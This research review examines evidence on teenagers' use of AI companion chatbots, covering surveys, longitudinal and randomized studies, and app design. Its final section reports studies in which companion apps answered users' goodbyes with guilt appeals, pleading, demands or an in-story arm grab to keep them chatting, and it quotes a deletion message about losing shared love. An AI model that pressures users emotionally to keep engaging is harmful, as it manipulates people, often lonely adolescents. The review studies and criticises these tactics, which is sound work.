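The two studies that did not select people for worrying about addiction are the most useful check on the Drexel study. Teenagers on general forums mentioned emotional support more often than dependence, and most of the signs of overreliance in the donated chats came from a handful of adults. Both results suggest the 318 posts in the Drexel study describe a troubled minority of users. Neither study can show how large that minority is, because one counted posts and the other studied adults who agreed to donate their conversations.

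## Surveys of how many teenagers use companions and how they fare

Drexel University stated in its press release that more than half of American teenagers regularly use companion chatbots. This estimate did not come from the Reddit posts, but it matches Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), a report on a national survey of 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17. Common Sense Media is an American nonprofit that rates media and technology for families and supports legislation to ban AI companions for minors.

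### Who counts as a companion user

In that survey, 72% of teenagers had used an AI companion at least once, and 52% were regular users, meaning they used one at least a few times a month. CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*, a summary for California school boards, reports that 21% of teenagers used companions a few times a week and 13% used them daily. The remaining 18% used them only a few times a month. The daily users would include teenagers who skip meals to keep chatting, like some in the Drexel study, but also those who send a character a few messages on the bus each morning.

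Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* instead reported that more than half of the 72% were regular users, which could mean as few as 37% of all teenagers. Common Sense Media's own press release, *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), listed "over half" among its results for teenagers in general, so the higher figure is correct. Axios had also corrected an earlier statement that these teenagers used companions every day.

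The 72% figure depends on a broad definition of AI companions. Common Sense Media described them to the teenagers as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want". It gave Character.AI and Replika as examples but also included ChatGPT and Claude when a teenager used them as companions. Homework helpers, image generators and voice assistants that only answer questions did not count. A teenager who had once told ChatGPT about a bad day could therefore be among the 72%.

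This definition is defensible because people can use a general assistant for company, but it makes the figure a poor guide to how many teenagers use apps like Character.AI. Michael Robb, who co-wrote the report, has described Character.AI as the most popular companion platform among teenagers, but that could be true even if most of the 72% had only ever confided in ChatGPT. People also seem to use the two kinds of app differently. Axios cited data from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz showing that people open companion apps more than ten times as often per month as general assistants. Those figures cover users of all ages, but they suggest that a combined category could hide a smaller group of much heavier users.

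### How the question changes the answer

A few months later, far fewer American teenagers told the Pew Research Center that they used chatbots for anything like companionship. *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) reports that 16% had used them for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. Many more had used them to find information (57%), get help with schoolwork (54%) or have fun (47%). According to Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily*, Pew surveyed 1,458 teenagers between September 25 and October 9, 2025, and weighted the answers to represent 13- to 17-year-olds who live with their parents.

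Three other surveys asked about feelings or companionship in other ways. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a census published in June, covered 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, asked people aged 12 to 21 whether they had used chatbots for mental health advice. In 2025, 19.2% had done so (KPRC Click2Houston, *Nearly 1 in 5 US teens and young adults*, 2026), up from 13.1% a year earlier (The Washington Times, 2026). The Jed Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that works to prevent suicide among young people, collected answers from more than 5,500 middle and high school students between October 2025 and April 2026.

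| Survey | Ages | What respondents had done | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media, 2025 | 13–17 | Used an AI companion, including ChatGPT used as one | 72% |
| The Jed Foundation, 2025–26 | Middle and high school | Used AI when sad, stressed or lonely | nearly 60% |
| Common Sense Media, 2026 | 9–17 | Used AI to discuss feelings or personal problems | about 32% |
| RAND, 2025 | 12–21 | Used a chatbot for mental health advice | 19.2% |
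| Pew Research Center, 2025 | 13–17 | Used a chatbot for casual conversation | 16% |
| Pew Research Center, 2025 | 13–17 | Used a chatbot for emotional support or advice | 12% |
| The Jed Foundation, 2025–26 | Middle and high school | Talked to AI for companionship | more than 10% |

The 32% is an estimate for all children in the census. It multiplies the 37% that Common Sense Media reported among children who used AI by the 86% of children who used it.

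The gap between 72% and 16% most likely comes from the surveys' wording. It is far too large to be chance, and most teenagers are unlikely to have given up companions over the summer of 2025. Someone who role-plays with a film character fits Common Sense Media's definition, but might have chosen "fun or entertainment" and nothing more personal in Pew's survey. Common Sense Media also gave examples of what people do with companions, which may have reminded teenagers of chats they would otherwise have forgotten.

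The Jed Foundation's figure of nearly 60% is probably broad for a similar reason. A student who asked ChatGPT for an outline while stressed about an essay could be counted as having used AI when stressed. When the foundation asked about companionship, the share was just over one in ten, close to Pew's figures. These lower figures are a better starting point than 72% for estimating how common the emotional reliance described by many of the Drexel teenagers is, although they miss people who use characters mainly for stories.

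Children use AI much more regularly for homework than for emotional support. Among the children in the June census who used AI, 85% had used it for schoolwork, and 48% did so at least weekly. 37% had used it to discuss feelings or personal problems, and about 13% did so at least weekly. The share who had used it this way rose with age, from 29% of AI users aged 9 to 12 to 48% of those aged 16 and 17. But only 5% of all the children said they would take a personal problem to a chatbot first, while 56% would go to a trusted adult and 32% to a friend.

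Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports that in a second Common Sense census, released on October 27, 2026, 77% of teenagers had used AI in their free time and 47% did so at least weekly. The institute, which belongs to Common Sense Media, based these figures on a national survey of 1,211 children aged 9 to 17. It counted chatbots and companions together, so the 77% does not mean that companion use has risen from 72%.

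### How hard it would be to stop

In the June census, Common Sense Media asked children who used AI how hard it would be "if you had to stop using AI for a month". Twenty percent said it would be somewhat or very hard, including 4% who said very hard. Among daily users, 42% expected it to be hard and 11% said it would be very hard. Of all users, 48% said it would not be hard at all.

The 42% figure for daily users is fairly imprecise. SSRS, which ran the survey, gave a margin of error of 3.8 percentage points for the whole sample, but only about 290 of the children used AI daily, so the margin for their figure is roughly eight points in either direction. Daily users were still clearly more likely to expect difficulty than weekly users (18%) or monthly users (6%).

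The question covered AI of every kind, including search summaries, image generators and writing assistants such as Grammarly. A teenager might dread a month without AI because they use it for a chemistry course. When Common Sense Media asked which AI tool children used most, 40% named ChatGPT and 24% named something from Google. It listed no category for companion apps. Character.AI had introduced its strict limits on minors four months before the survey, so some of its former users may have moved elsewhere.

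The children were predicting how they would feel during a month without AI, whereas the Drexel teenagers who relapsed had tried to quit. Many of the children had presumably never gone that long without AI since they started using it, so some might find it harder than they expected and others easier.

Common Sense Media counted three answers as signs of dependency: expecting difficulty in stopping AI use for a month, agreeing with a statement about having difficulty starting or finishing homework without AI, and agreeing that "Sometimes I feel that AI understands me better than most people do". Of the children who used AI, 29% showed at least one sign, rising to 36% among 16- and 17-year-olds and 52% among daily users. Only 4% of users showed all three.

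Zimmermann, in *New youth research identifies signs of AI dependency*, called this one of the first times the organization had obtained such data. The sample was national, but the three questions are a very short measure of dependence and have no cutoff for a disorder. They do not cover failed attempts to cut down, lost sleep or neglected friends. A child who struggles with homework when ChatGPT is unavailable would count toward the 29%, even if the child never talks to it about anything else.

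The statement about being understood is the closest to what the Drexel teenagers wrote about. Of all AI users, 11% agreed with it, including 25% of those who had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI and 3% of those who had not. Agreement was also more common among children who found it hard to make friends (22%) than among those who found it easy (8%). Agreement is not necessarily a sign of trouble, since a 14-year-old may feel misunderstood by most people with or without a chatbot.

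MindSite News' *1 in 8 Youth Turn to AI for Mental Health* reported on a survey of 1,340 people aged 13 to 24 by the research company Surgo Health. The survey classed 9% of AI users as "emotionally entangled superusers". Many of these superusers had experienced bullying, violence at home or put-downs from their parents. The label describes heavy users with serious emotional needs, so the 9% is not the share of young people who are addicted.

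For comparison with older technology, Common Sense Media's earlier research found that more than two-thirds of 11- to 17-year-olds had trouble putting technology down or used it to escape bad feelings, and that 18% often felt restless or irritated without the internet or their phone. In the October census, 4% of young people named ChatGPT as the one platform they could not live without, while 32% of teenagers named YouTube. This suggests that most teenagers would give up ChatGPT before YouTube, though a few may still be strongly attached to a chatbot.

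### Emotional support and mental health

In preliminary results from July 2026, the Jed Foundation reported that students who turned to AI for emotional support tended to have poorer mental health, more loneliness and a greater history of suicidal thoughts and behaviors. It found the same pattern among students who used AI for companionship, for advice on solving problems or when experiencing difficult emotions.

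On October 27, The Jed Foundation issued a second release, *New JED Research Shows Link Between Teens' AI Use, Suicidal Thoughts* (2026). Two weeks later, Education Week published an interview by Langreo, *Students Who Turn to AI for Emotional Support Report Worse Mental Health* (2026). Both headlines describe an association, which is the most a single survey can establish, but a worried parent could easily read either as saying that AI caused the harm.

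Heavy chatbot use could lead to poor mental health or result from it. A student who feels hopeless at night may open a chatbot because everyone else is asleep. Another may start out fairly content, spend more and more evenings with a chatbot and lose touch with friends. Both would report heavy use and poor mental health when surveyed. The order is especially uncertain for suicidal thoughts, because a student who reports a history of them may have had them before ever using AI.

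Something else could also cause both loneliness and heavier AI use. A student who has just changed schools may be lonely and have little to do in the evenings, and would probably use AI more even if it had no effect on loneliness. Researchers who follow the same people over time can at least establish which came first.

The foundation's students came from 21 schools and school districts that had enrolled in its programs, which aim to improve mental health and prevent suicide. Schools may join because their students are struggling or because their staff already take mental health seriously, so the percentages may not apply to American students in general. This matters less when comparing students who used AI for support with those who did not, since both groups came from the same set of schools.

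The June census found a similar pattern in a national sample. Among children who used AI daily, 54% felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used it less than once a month or never. Daily users rated their happiness at 7.9 out of 10 on average, and children who never used AI rated theirs at 8.5. A difference of 0.6 points would be hard to notice in any one child. Common Sense Media said it could not tell whether AI use led to loneliness, loneliness led to AI use, or other factors contributed to both.

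Among children who used AI, 45% of those who felt lonely at least some of the time had discussed feelings or personal problems with it, compared with 31% of those who rarely or never felt lonely. This fits the idea that young people use chatbots to make up for a lack of company. So does the Surgo survey, which the Jed Foundation helped to run, and in which 65% said they had turned to generative AI because they had no one they trusted to confide in. Young people whose caregivers had not supported them when they asked for help were also two to three times as likely to have used it for their mental health.

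These answers are good evidence that isolation often comes before the chats. But they give no reason to think the chats are harmless, because a lonely teenager could find some relief in a chatbot and still end up lonelier after several months.

### Contented users and hidden ones

The surveys include many teenagers who would have had no reason to post on Reddit about quitting. In the RAND survey, most of those who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice found the advice helpful. In the 2025 Common Sense survey, 80% of companion users spent more time with real friends than with companions. Some had practiced skills with a chatbot, such as starting a conversation or settling a disagreement, and then used them in real life. These results fit poorly with the statement by Common Sense's chief executive, James Steyer, that a generation was "replacing human connection with machines".

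CBS News reported that 31% of teenagers found talking with AI companions at least as satisfying as talking with real friends, and Axios reported that 67% found it less satisfying. These figures add up to 98%, so both must be shares of companion users, because the 28% of teenagers who had never tried a companion could not have compared the two. That 31% of users is about 22% of all teenagers. About a third of users had chosen to discuss something important with a companion instead of a person, and 34% had felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did.

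In the October census, only 11% of the teenagers who used AI in their free time said they enjoyed it "a lot", and AI had the widest gap between use and enjoyment of any screen activity in the survey. The institute suggested that teenagers may see AI as a tool, like a word processor, or may have mixed feelings about using it. Mixed feelings would fit the Drexel posts, in which many teenagers resented an app they kept opening, but seeing AI as a tool is probably far more common.

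Surveys can also compare groups that the Drexel team could not separate. Digital Wellness Lab's *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect* (2026) found that 40% of American boys frequently used AI for role-play, compared with 23% of girls, and that 46% of boys saw a chatbot as a potential friend, compared with 33% of girls. If role-play is as absorbing as users in Shen and colleagues' study described, boys may be at greater risk of overreliance, though these figures do not measure harm.

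These surveys leave out the detail of why teenagers answer as they do. Asked about a month without AI, the teenager who cried because a favorite bot was down, the one who kept reinstalling the app when feeling low, and someone with three essays due might all choose "very hard," though their reasons differ and they would need different help. Respondents also report their use from memory, and nobody checked their answers against app records.

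Some teenagers may not report the use that researchers most want to know about. Nearly two-thirds of the young people in the RAND survey who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had never told anyone about it. SSRS invited children to the June census through their parents, and a child who answers with family nearby may not want to admit that a chatbot feels more understanding than they do.

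## Studies that follow users over time and controlled trials

The surveys did not establish whether companion use makes people lonelier or whether lonely people use companions more. Loneliness and companion use could also reinforce each other, as Gong and Li thought had happened to some of the students they interviewed.

Researchers have two main ways to separate these possibilities. They can question the same people again months later and check which earlier answers predicted later ones, or they can decide at random who gets a chatbot and compare the groups. Random assignment is the stronger test because it spreads lonely and contented people roughly evenly across the groups. But it is hard to keep up for long, and researchers can't randomly assign people to fall in love with a character.

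### A year with adult users of Character.AI

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) reports on adults who used Character.AI, the same app as the Drexel teenagers. The researchers surveyed 1,182 people, then surveyed 439 of them again an average of 12 months later. The participants lived in the United States, had used the app for more than a month and were recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They were aged 18 to 90 at the start, with a median age of 27.

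The researchers measured three kinds of engagement. "Interaction intensity" combined how much time people spent chatting, how much the chats had become part of their routine, and how sorry they would be to lose them. "Companionship use" was how much they treated the chatbots as company, and "self-disclosure" was how freely they told the chatbots personal things. Participants also rated six statements about their well-being from 1 to 7, covering satisfaction with life, good feelings, bad feelings, loneliness, belonging and support. In the second survey only, they reported how much time they spent with other people in person.

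About a quarter of the 439 had stopped using chatbots by then. Among the rest, heavy users mostly stayed heavy users. Intense use at the start also predicted more companionship use and more self-disclosure a year later, so some people seem to have started using chatbots for other reasons and later turned to them for companionship.

Participants who kept up their engagement had slightly lower well-being at the second survey than expected from their first answers. For interaction intensity, Zhang and colleagues multiplied the link between early and later use (0.42) by the link between later use and well-being (−0.08), which gives about −0.03. The same calculation gave −0.02 for both companionship use and self-disclosure.

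These figures are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores are spread. Judging by the spread of the answers, −0.03 is about 0.04 of a point on the seven-point scale, so someone whose early use was well above average would score a few hundredths of a point lower a year later by this route. The result for companionship use appeared when the researchers measured that use from people's own descriptions of their chatbots, but when they measured it from the reasons people had picked from a list, the result was weak enough that it could be due to chance.

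In the second path, people who used chatbots more intensively at the second survey spent less time with others in person (−0.17), and people who spent more time with others had higher well-being (0.14). Multiplying the two numbers gives about −0.02.

According to the abstract, lower in-person interaction "mainly explained" the links between chatbot use and well-being, but its role appears smaller in the reported figures. The total association between interaction intensity and well-being was about −0.08, and −0.06 of it remained after the researchers accounted for in-person time. That remainder was not statistically significant, but it was more than twice as large as the part that in-person time explained. Half of the well-being statements were about loneliness, belonging and support, so people who saw others less would tend to score lower on them regardless of their chatbot use.

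### Missing participants and the order of events

The study lost 63% of its participants between the two surveys, mostly because they had left Prolific and the researchers could not contact them. This accounted for about 704 of the 743 missing people. Roughly nine in ten participants still on the site took part again.

Heavier users and happier people were both less likely to return, so the dropout could bias the results. An increase of one standard deviation in interaction intensity lowered the odds of returning by about 37%, and the same increase in well-being lowered them by about 27%. The results understate the harm of heavy use if many of the heavy users who left had become too absorbed or unhappy to answer surveys, but overstate it if most were happy people who preferred to spend their time on other things.

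Zhang and colleagues tried to correct for dropout with a Heckman model, which estimates each person's chance of returning and adjusts the results accordingly. The model can use only what the researchers recorded. Someone whose marriage ended a month after the first survey might have both chatted more and stopped answering surveys, and the model could not adjust for that.

The missing participants also make the raw averages misleading as a measure of change over the year, because the people who returned for the second survey had been less happy from the beginning. Average agreement with "I am satisfied with my life" was 4.99 among all 1,182 people in the first survey and 4.41 among those who returned for the second.

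Even if no one had dropped out, two surveys could not have shown what caused what. The researchers proposed that chatbot use reduces human contact, which then lowers well-being. To show this, they would need to observe the three in that order, but they measured human contact only in the second survey, along with later chatbot use and well-being. If a 26-year-old moved to a new city, saw fewer people, became unhappy and then started using a chatbot more, her answers would fit the proposed path just as well, even though her chatbot use increased last.

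The published models also have no path from early well-being to later chatbot use, so they could not show whether unhappy people went on to use the app more. In a further check, the researchers simulated people's use at points between the two surveys. The closer the simulated use was to the first survey, the weaker its association with lower well-being. This is consistent with harm that builds up only with recent use, but also with people chatting more because they are currently unhappy. The researchers acknowledged that two surveys can't fully capture effects that may run in both directions, and recommended three or more.

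### Four weeks of assigned conversations

Random assignment avoids many of these problems. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers worked at the MIT Media Lab and at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Participants averaged about 40 years old, and 71.5% had never used a companion chatbot.

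The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of three versions of ChatGPT: text, a neutral voice, or a more expressive "engaging" voice. They also assigned the topics at random. Some participants received a personal prompt each day, such as reflecting on what they were most grateful for. Others received impersonal prompts, such as how historical events had shaped modern technology, and the rest talked about whatever they liked.

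These choices made small differences, none larger than about a tenth of a point on scales that ran from 1 to 4 or 1 to 5. Participants who used either voice ended the month slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent than those who typed, at least among people who chatted for the same amount of time. Personal topics left people slightly lonelier than free conversation did, but slightly less dependent.

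Even the comparison between voice and text is less reliable than random assignment suggests. People with the engaging voice chatted for 6.2 minutes a day on average, and people with text for 4.4. So when the researchers compared participants who had chatted for equal times, they matched fairly ordinary voice users with unusually keen text users, which could make text look worse than it is.

The best-known worry about chatbots, that heavy use makes people lonely, relates to a different result. Participants who chatted longer were lonelier at the end, socialized less, and showed more emotional dependence and problematic use. They chose how long to chat, so this is a correlation, even though it comes from a randomized trial by Fang and colleagues. The researchers accounted for starting levels, so the result does not simply reflect people who were already lonely. It could still reflect people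 chatting more because their month was going badly.

As daily use rose, dependence rose more steeply among people assigned impersonal topics than among those who could talk about anything. This fits poorly with the idea that intimate conversation creates dependence. The researchers suggested that some heavy users might come to rely on a chatbot for decisions and problem-solving, which is quite different from the attachments described in the Drexel posts.

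The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can compare kinds of chatbot conversation but can't show whether having them was better or worse than having none. Across all the groups, people became slightly less lonely and socialized slightly less over the four weeks, but the season or the holidays could have caused either change.

### Companion chats against word games

A smaller trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), included the missing comparison. It randomly assigned 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing the word games Wordle, Connections and the Mini Crossword. The two Princeton researchers published their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance, which made it harder to pick the most striking results afterward. Participants sent screenshots to prove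 they had done the task, and the 155 who finished did it on about 6.6 days a week.

The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought the task had affected their relationships. However, the chatbot group initially had a stronger desire for company, support or someone to talk to, averaging 1.95 on a five-point scale after one week, compared with 1.46 for the word-game group. The gap was similar after two weeks and had disappeared by the end of the third. Guingrich and Graziano interpreted this difference as a wish to connect with other people, but the questions did not mention people, so some participants may have wanted more time with the chatbot.

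Participants who wanted company at the start tended to see Replika as more humanlike, and those who saw it that way tended to say it had affected their relationships more, usually for the better. Their social health scores showed no matching change, so a person can believe that a chatbot has improved their friendships when the friendships have changed little. Participants with poorer mental health, lower self-esteem and more loneliness did not report larger effects than the others.

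Four weeks after the trial ended, the researchers asked participants whether they had continued. Sixty-five people in each group answered. Forty of the word-game players (62%) had kept playing for at least a few days, compared with 14 of the Replika users (22%) who had kept chatting. At the time of the follow-up, 26 people were still playing and six were still chatting.

This result is good evidence against the idea that companion chatbots hook most people who try them. It is weaker evidence about addiction, because the researchers counted only whether people continued. Wordle offers one puzzle a day, so it can easily become a habit but is hard to play for hours. Replika users who continued may have enjoyed it or found it hard to stop, and only the second group would resemble the Drexel teenagers.

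With fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial was also too small to reliably detect differences below about 0.45 standard deviations. The association that Zhang and colleagues found was about a fifteenth of that size, so the two studies do not contradict each other.

Other trials in which people were assigned to chat with a bot have also found modest changes. Guingrich and Graziano described a five-week study by Chandra and colleagues (2025), in which 89 people had social and emotional conversations with general chatbots such as ChatGPT, and 60 others used AI as they normally would. The first group became more attached to their chatbots but not more dependent on them. In an earlier study by Croes and Antheunis (2021), 118 people had seven short conversations with an older chatbot, Mitsuku, over three weeks. They liked it less over time and did not consider it a friend at the end.

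### Short-term relief from loneliness

Some experiments have found that people feel less lonely right after talking with a companion. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), one group talked with a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week, and a control group also took part every day. A third group only imagined the conversations and predicted how lonely they would feel before and after each one.

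Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, who co-wrote that paper, summarized its results in a later review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). He reports that talking with a companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking with a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube or writing a journal. People seemed to benefit because they felt heard. Each day's conversation brought relief, but the effect did not build up over the week.

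This kind of relief can be valuable. It also gives a lonely person a reason to come back every night, which may help explain how a teenager could find the chats comforting and still come to feel dependent on them.

De Freitas described a 2026 study by Ruo-Ning Li, Dunigan Folk and colleagues, who found that texting daily with a randomly chosen person reduced loneliness more than texting with a supportive chatbot. A random stranger is a low standard for companionship, but the comparison may still have favored the humans because the pairs had first met briefly in person and it was unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

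The review also covers a six-week study in which college students who received a companion app designed for wellness reported better well-being, less loneliness and a stronger connection to their university than students who received no app. Because the comparison group got nothing, some of the improvement may have come from expecting the app to help. A wellness app may also have little in common with a chatbot character that pleads with users not to leave.

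Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, made a similar distinction after reviewing 58 sources. They found the best evidence of benefit for therapy chatbots, which deliver structured mental health exercises and can reduce symptoms in the short term. Evidence that open-ended companions reduce loneliness over the long term was still emerging, and the reviewers warned against applying the therapy results to these companions.

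### Evidence on adolescents

The largest study in Dagnino and colleagues' review, *AI Technology panic* (Huang, Lai and colleagues, 2024), followed 3,843 adolescents in China. It measured their mental health problems and AI dependence twice, then used a cross-lagged panel model to test whether each predicted a later change in the other.

Suppose two 14-year-olds are equally dependent on AI in the first survey, but one is more depressed. If the more depressed one is more dependent by the second survey, and this pattern holds across thousands of pairs, depression probably came before the increase in dependence. The same test works in reverse, with two students who are equally depressed but differ in how much they depend on AI.

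According to Nagata and colleagues, anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health. *Using Machine-Learning and Network Analysis to Investigate the Risk Factors*, a later study of AI dependence, added that wanting to escape and wanting social contact helped explain the connection. It also contrasted the one-way result with research on internet addiction, which has found influence in both directions.

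This supports the idea that young people use AI to compensate for other problems, and it is the only evidence here that tests both directions in teenagers. But the researchers submitted their article in September 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT, so it offers little evidence about the effects of years of nightly conversation with a character. They measured dependence on AI in general, with questions adapted from a smartphone addiction scale. A third factor, such as bullying, could have raised both depression and later AI use. AI could also have worsened the mental health of a few students without this showing up in the result for the whole sample.

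Nagata and colleagues called longitudinal evidence on adolescents "especially limited". Dagnino and colleagues found that most of the studies in their review had surveyed people only once. They also found a consistent link between depression and addiction-like AI use, but its direction remained unclear.

Fang's and Guingrich's trials enrolled only adults, and there are reasons to expect teenagers to react differently. Neugnot-Cerioli (2026), in *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI*, drew on developmental research and expert consultations. In adolescence, sensitivity to rewards tends to develop before the ability to control impulses and plan ahead, and other people's approval matters a great deal. A chatbot that always replies warmly might therefore be harder for a 14-year-old to stop using than for a 40-year-old. Neugnot-Cerioli also cited research by Kim and colleagues (2025) suggesting that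 a more personal chatbot style appeals especially to teenagers who are stressed, anxious or on poor terms with family and friends.

Teenagers may also have more to lose than adults, who have already had years of practice at getting along with others before they spend a month chatting. Teenagers are still learning how, partly through embarrassment, disagreement and making up afterward, and a chatbot that nearly always agrees gives them little practice. On the other hand, Neugnot-Cerioli thought the same sensitivity to feedback could help teenagers benefit more than adults from a well-designed tool, such as one that let them rehearse a difficult conversation.

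The data on age are mixed. Dagnino and colleagues found that younger people were at greater risk of addiction-like use. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, older participants were slightly more likely to end up emotionally dependent, but all the participants were adults. The adult trials make it less likely that a few minutes of daily chatting harms most teenagers, but they are weak evidence about the effects on a lonely 14-year-old who chats all evening.

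### Small average effects and serious individual harm

The trials found small effects or none, while some of the Drexel teenagers described skipping meals, failing classes and being unable to stop. Both can be accurate, because an average can barely change even when a few people are badly affected. If three users in 100 lose one standard deviation of well-being, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the bottom sixth, and the other 97 are unaffected, the average falls by only 0.03 standard deviations. If another three users gain as much as the first three lost, the average does not change.

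A small trial can also miss such people. Seventy-eight participants in the chatbot group completed the trial by Guingrich and Graziano. If one user in 100 developed a serious dependence, a group of that size would have about a 46% chance of including no affected users.

The participants also chatted much less than the teenagers who asked for help. The table shows the estimated total time a typical participant spent with a chatbot, based on the measured average for Fang's trial and the required minimum for the others.

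| Trial | Time per day | Length | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* | 15 minutes | 7 days | about 1¾ hours |
| Fang and colleagues | 5.3 minutes | 28 days | about 2½ hours |
| Guingrich and Graziano | at least 10 minutes | 21 days | about 3½ hours |
| Chandra and colleagues | at least 10 minutes | 5 weeks | about 6 hours |

Character.AI's chief executive put average use of the app at 80 minutes a day. At that rate, a user would exceed the total use required in most of these trials within three days. Even the heaviest user in Fang's trial averaged less than 28 minutes a day. One teenager in the Drexel sample remembered spending more than ten hours a day on the app, which is more in one day than any of these trials required in total.

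People who join a trial also differ from people who go looking for a companion. A researcher can tell someone to open Replika every day, but that person has not chosen a character to be their father or come home from a bad day at school wanting to talk to him. In Fang's trial, people who had used companion chatbots before tended to become more emotionally dependent on ChatGPT than the others. They may have learned to depend on chatbots by using companions, or they may already have been prone to becoming attached to them.

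*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), a further analysis of the same trial, concluded that emotional support from AI is better only for people who choose it. It also found that this support can shift people's preferences even when they did not choose it. If these findings hold, trials that assign conversations may understate both the comfort that companions give to people who want them and the difficulty of giving them up.

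A trial of existing users would come closer to the Drexel teenagers' situation. Researchers could recruit teenagers who already chat for hours a day and want to cut down, and ask a random half to take two weeks off while the others wait their turn. If chatting had been reducing their sleep and time with friends, the first group should start to recover both. If it had mainly been making up for a lack of company, some of that group might become lonelier. The researchers would need parents' consent and would have to have other support ready for anyone who relied on a chatbot to cope with suicidal thoughts.

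## Leaving the app: product design, the authors' proposals and age limits

A companion app may make it harder for a teenager to take a break from it. Character.AI showed users who were about to delete their accounts a message about losing "the love that we shared". The message presented deletion as the end of a relationship, whereas most apps warn that it will erase the user's data. The message was part of the app's interface, so someone at the company presumably chose the words.

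### Emotional pressure at goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot, although they could just close the app. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found farewells in 11% to 23% of conversations in three sets of chat records. The share was higher in longer conversations and passed 50% in some of the longest. A goodbye gives the company a chance to respond just before the user leaves.

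The researchers tested how six popular companion apps responded when a user said goodbye. The language model GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with a chatbot and then sending a goodbye picked at random from a prepared list, such as "I think I'll log off now". The team collected 200 replies from each app, using new accounts or fresh conversations so that earlier chats would not affect the results. Two of the authors then classified the replies and agreed almost perfectly on which ones used emotional pressure.

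| App | Replies with emotional pressure, out of 200 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 | 59% |
| Talkie | 114 | 57% |
| Replika | 62 | 31% |
| Character.AI | 53 | 26.5% |
| Chai | 27 | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0 | 0% |

The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for the five apps that used such tactics. Across all 1,200 replies, the share was 31%. In about a third of the replies that pressured the user to stay, the character suggested that the user was leaving too soon. In others, the character appeared hurt, demanded an answer or hinted at something worth staying for. In 50 replies, the character refused to let the user go, sometimes grabbing an arm or wrist.

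The audit recorded what the chatbots wrote, so it can't show whether the companies intended those replies. On Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters at random. A language model playing a jealous vampire, for example, may plead with a user not to leave because such characters do so in fiction. But a company can test for these replies and block them. The result for Flourish, a wellness app, shows that a companion chatbot can let people leave without pressuring them to stay.

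De Freitas and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,161 adults to test whether the tactics keep people chatting. Each participant talked for 15 minutes with a chatbot called Jessie and then said goodbye. The researchers randomly assigned Jessie to answer with either a friendly farewell or one of five manipulative replies from the audit. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

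| Jessie's reply | Average time spent afterward | Average messages sent afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Begging the user not to leave | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Surprise that the user was leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Complaint about not getting an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Wanting to say "one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

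The abstract gives the largest increase as 14 times, though the average message counts imply nearly 16. Both ratios are large because hardly anyone wrote back after a friendly farewell, and the extra time was only 82 seconds. Many of the extra messages were second attempts to leave. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had replied to a manipulative message, and in about three-quarters of them the person repeated that they were going. Many were polite about it. After Jessie seized one participant by the arm, the participant offered to come back after 8 p.m.

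Curiosity and anger helped explain why people kept writing, but guilt did not. The researchers had expected little guilt after one short conversation. In a second experiment, the "one more thing" reply worked equally well after 5 and 15 minutes of chatting, but neither is long enough to form much of a bond. A teenager who has talked to the same character every night for months may well feel guilty. In the September preprint by Namvarpour and colleagues, one user described a character that seemed upset whenever the user said they would be away for a while.

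In his 2026 review, De Freitas argued that such displays make leaving harder because the user would both lose a source of comfort and seem to abandon someone in need. He predicted that the tactics would work better on more attached users, a prediction that the experiments with Jessie did not test. He recommended keeping features such as steady availability and sympathetic replies, but removing guilt appeals and pretended distress.

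Unhappy customers may not be enough to make companies do this. In another experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, 1,137 adults read a goodbye exchange from an imaginary app. The begging and arm-grabbing replies made participants much more inclined to stop using the app and to criticize it to others. The "one more thing" reply, which had kept people chatting longest, had no detectable effect on either.

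### The CARE framework

Namvarpour and colleagues proposed designing chatbots that teenagers could leave more easily. They called their framework CARE, for Comprehensive needs, Attachment-awareness, Respectful empathy and Ease of exit. They drew on earlier work about helping people stop using a product and on attachment theory, which concerns how people seek comfort and security from those close to them.

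*Comprehensive needs* means planning for the many reasons people use a chatbot, whatever its official purpose. The authors based this principle on posts by teenagers who had turned to chatbots for emotional support, including those who had created characters to stand in for a parent. They also mentioned a customer who asked Taco Bell's ordering chatbot for 18,000 water bottles. Since people use even an ordering chatbot in ways its designers didn't intend, a company that offers millions of characters should expect some users to bring it their grief or thoughts of self-harm. The authors wanted teenagers and mental health professionals to help with design from the start, and companies to install software that detects dangerous conversations.

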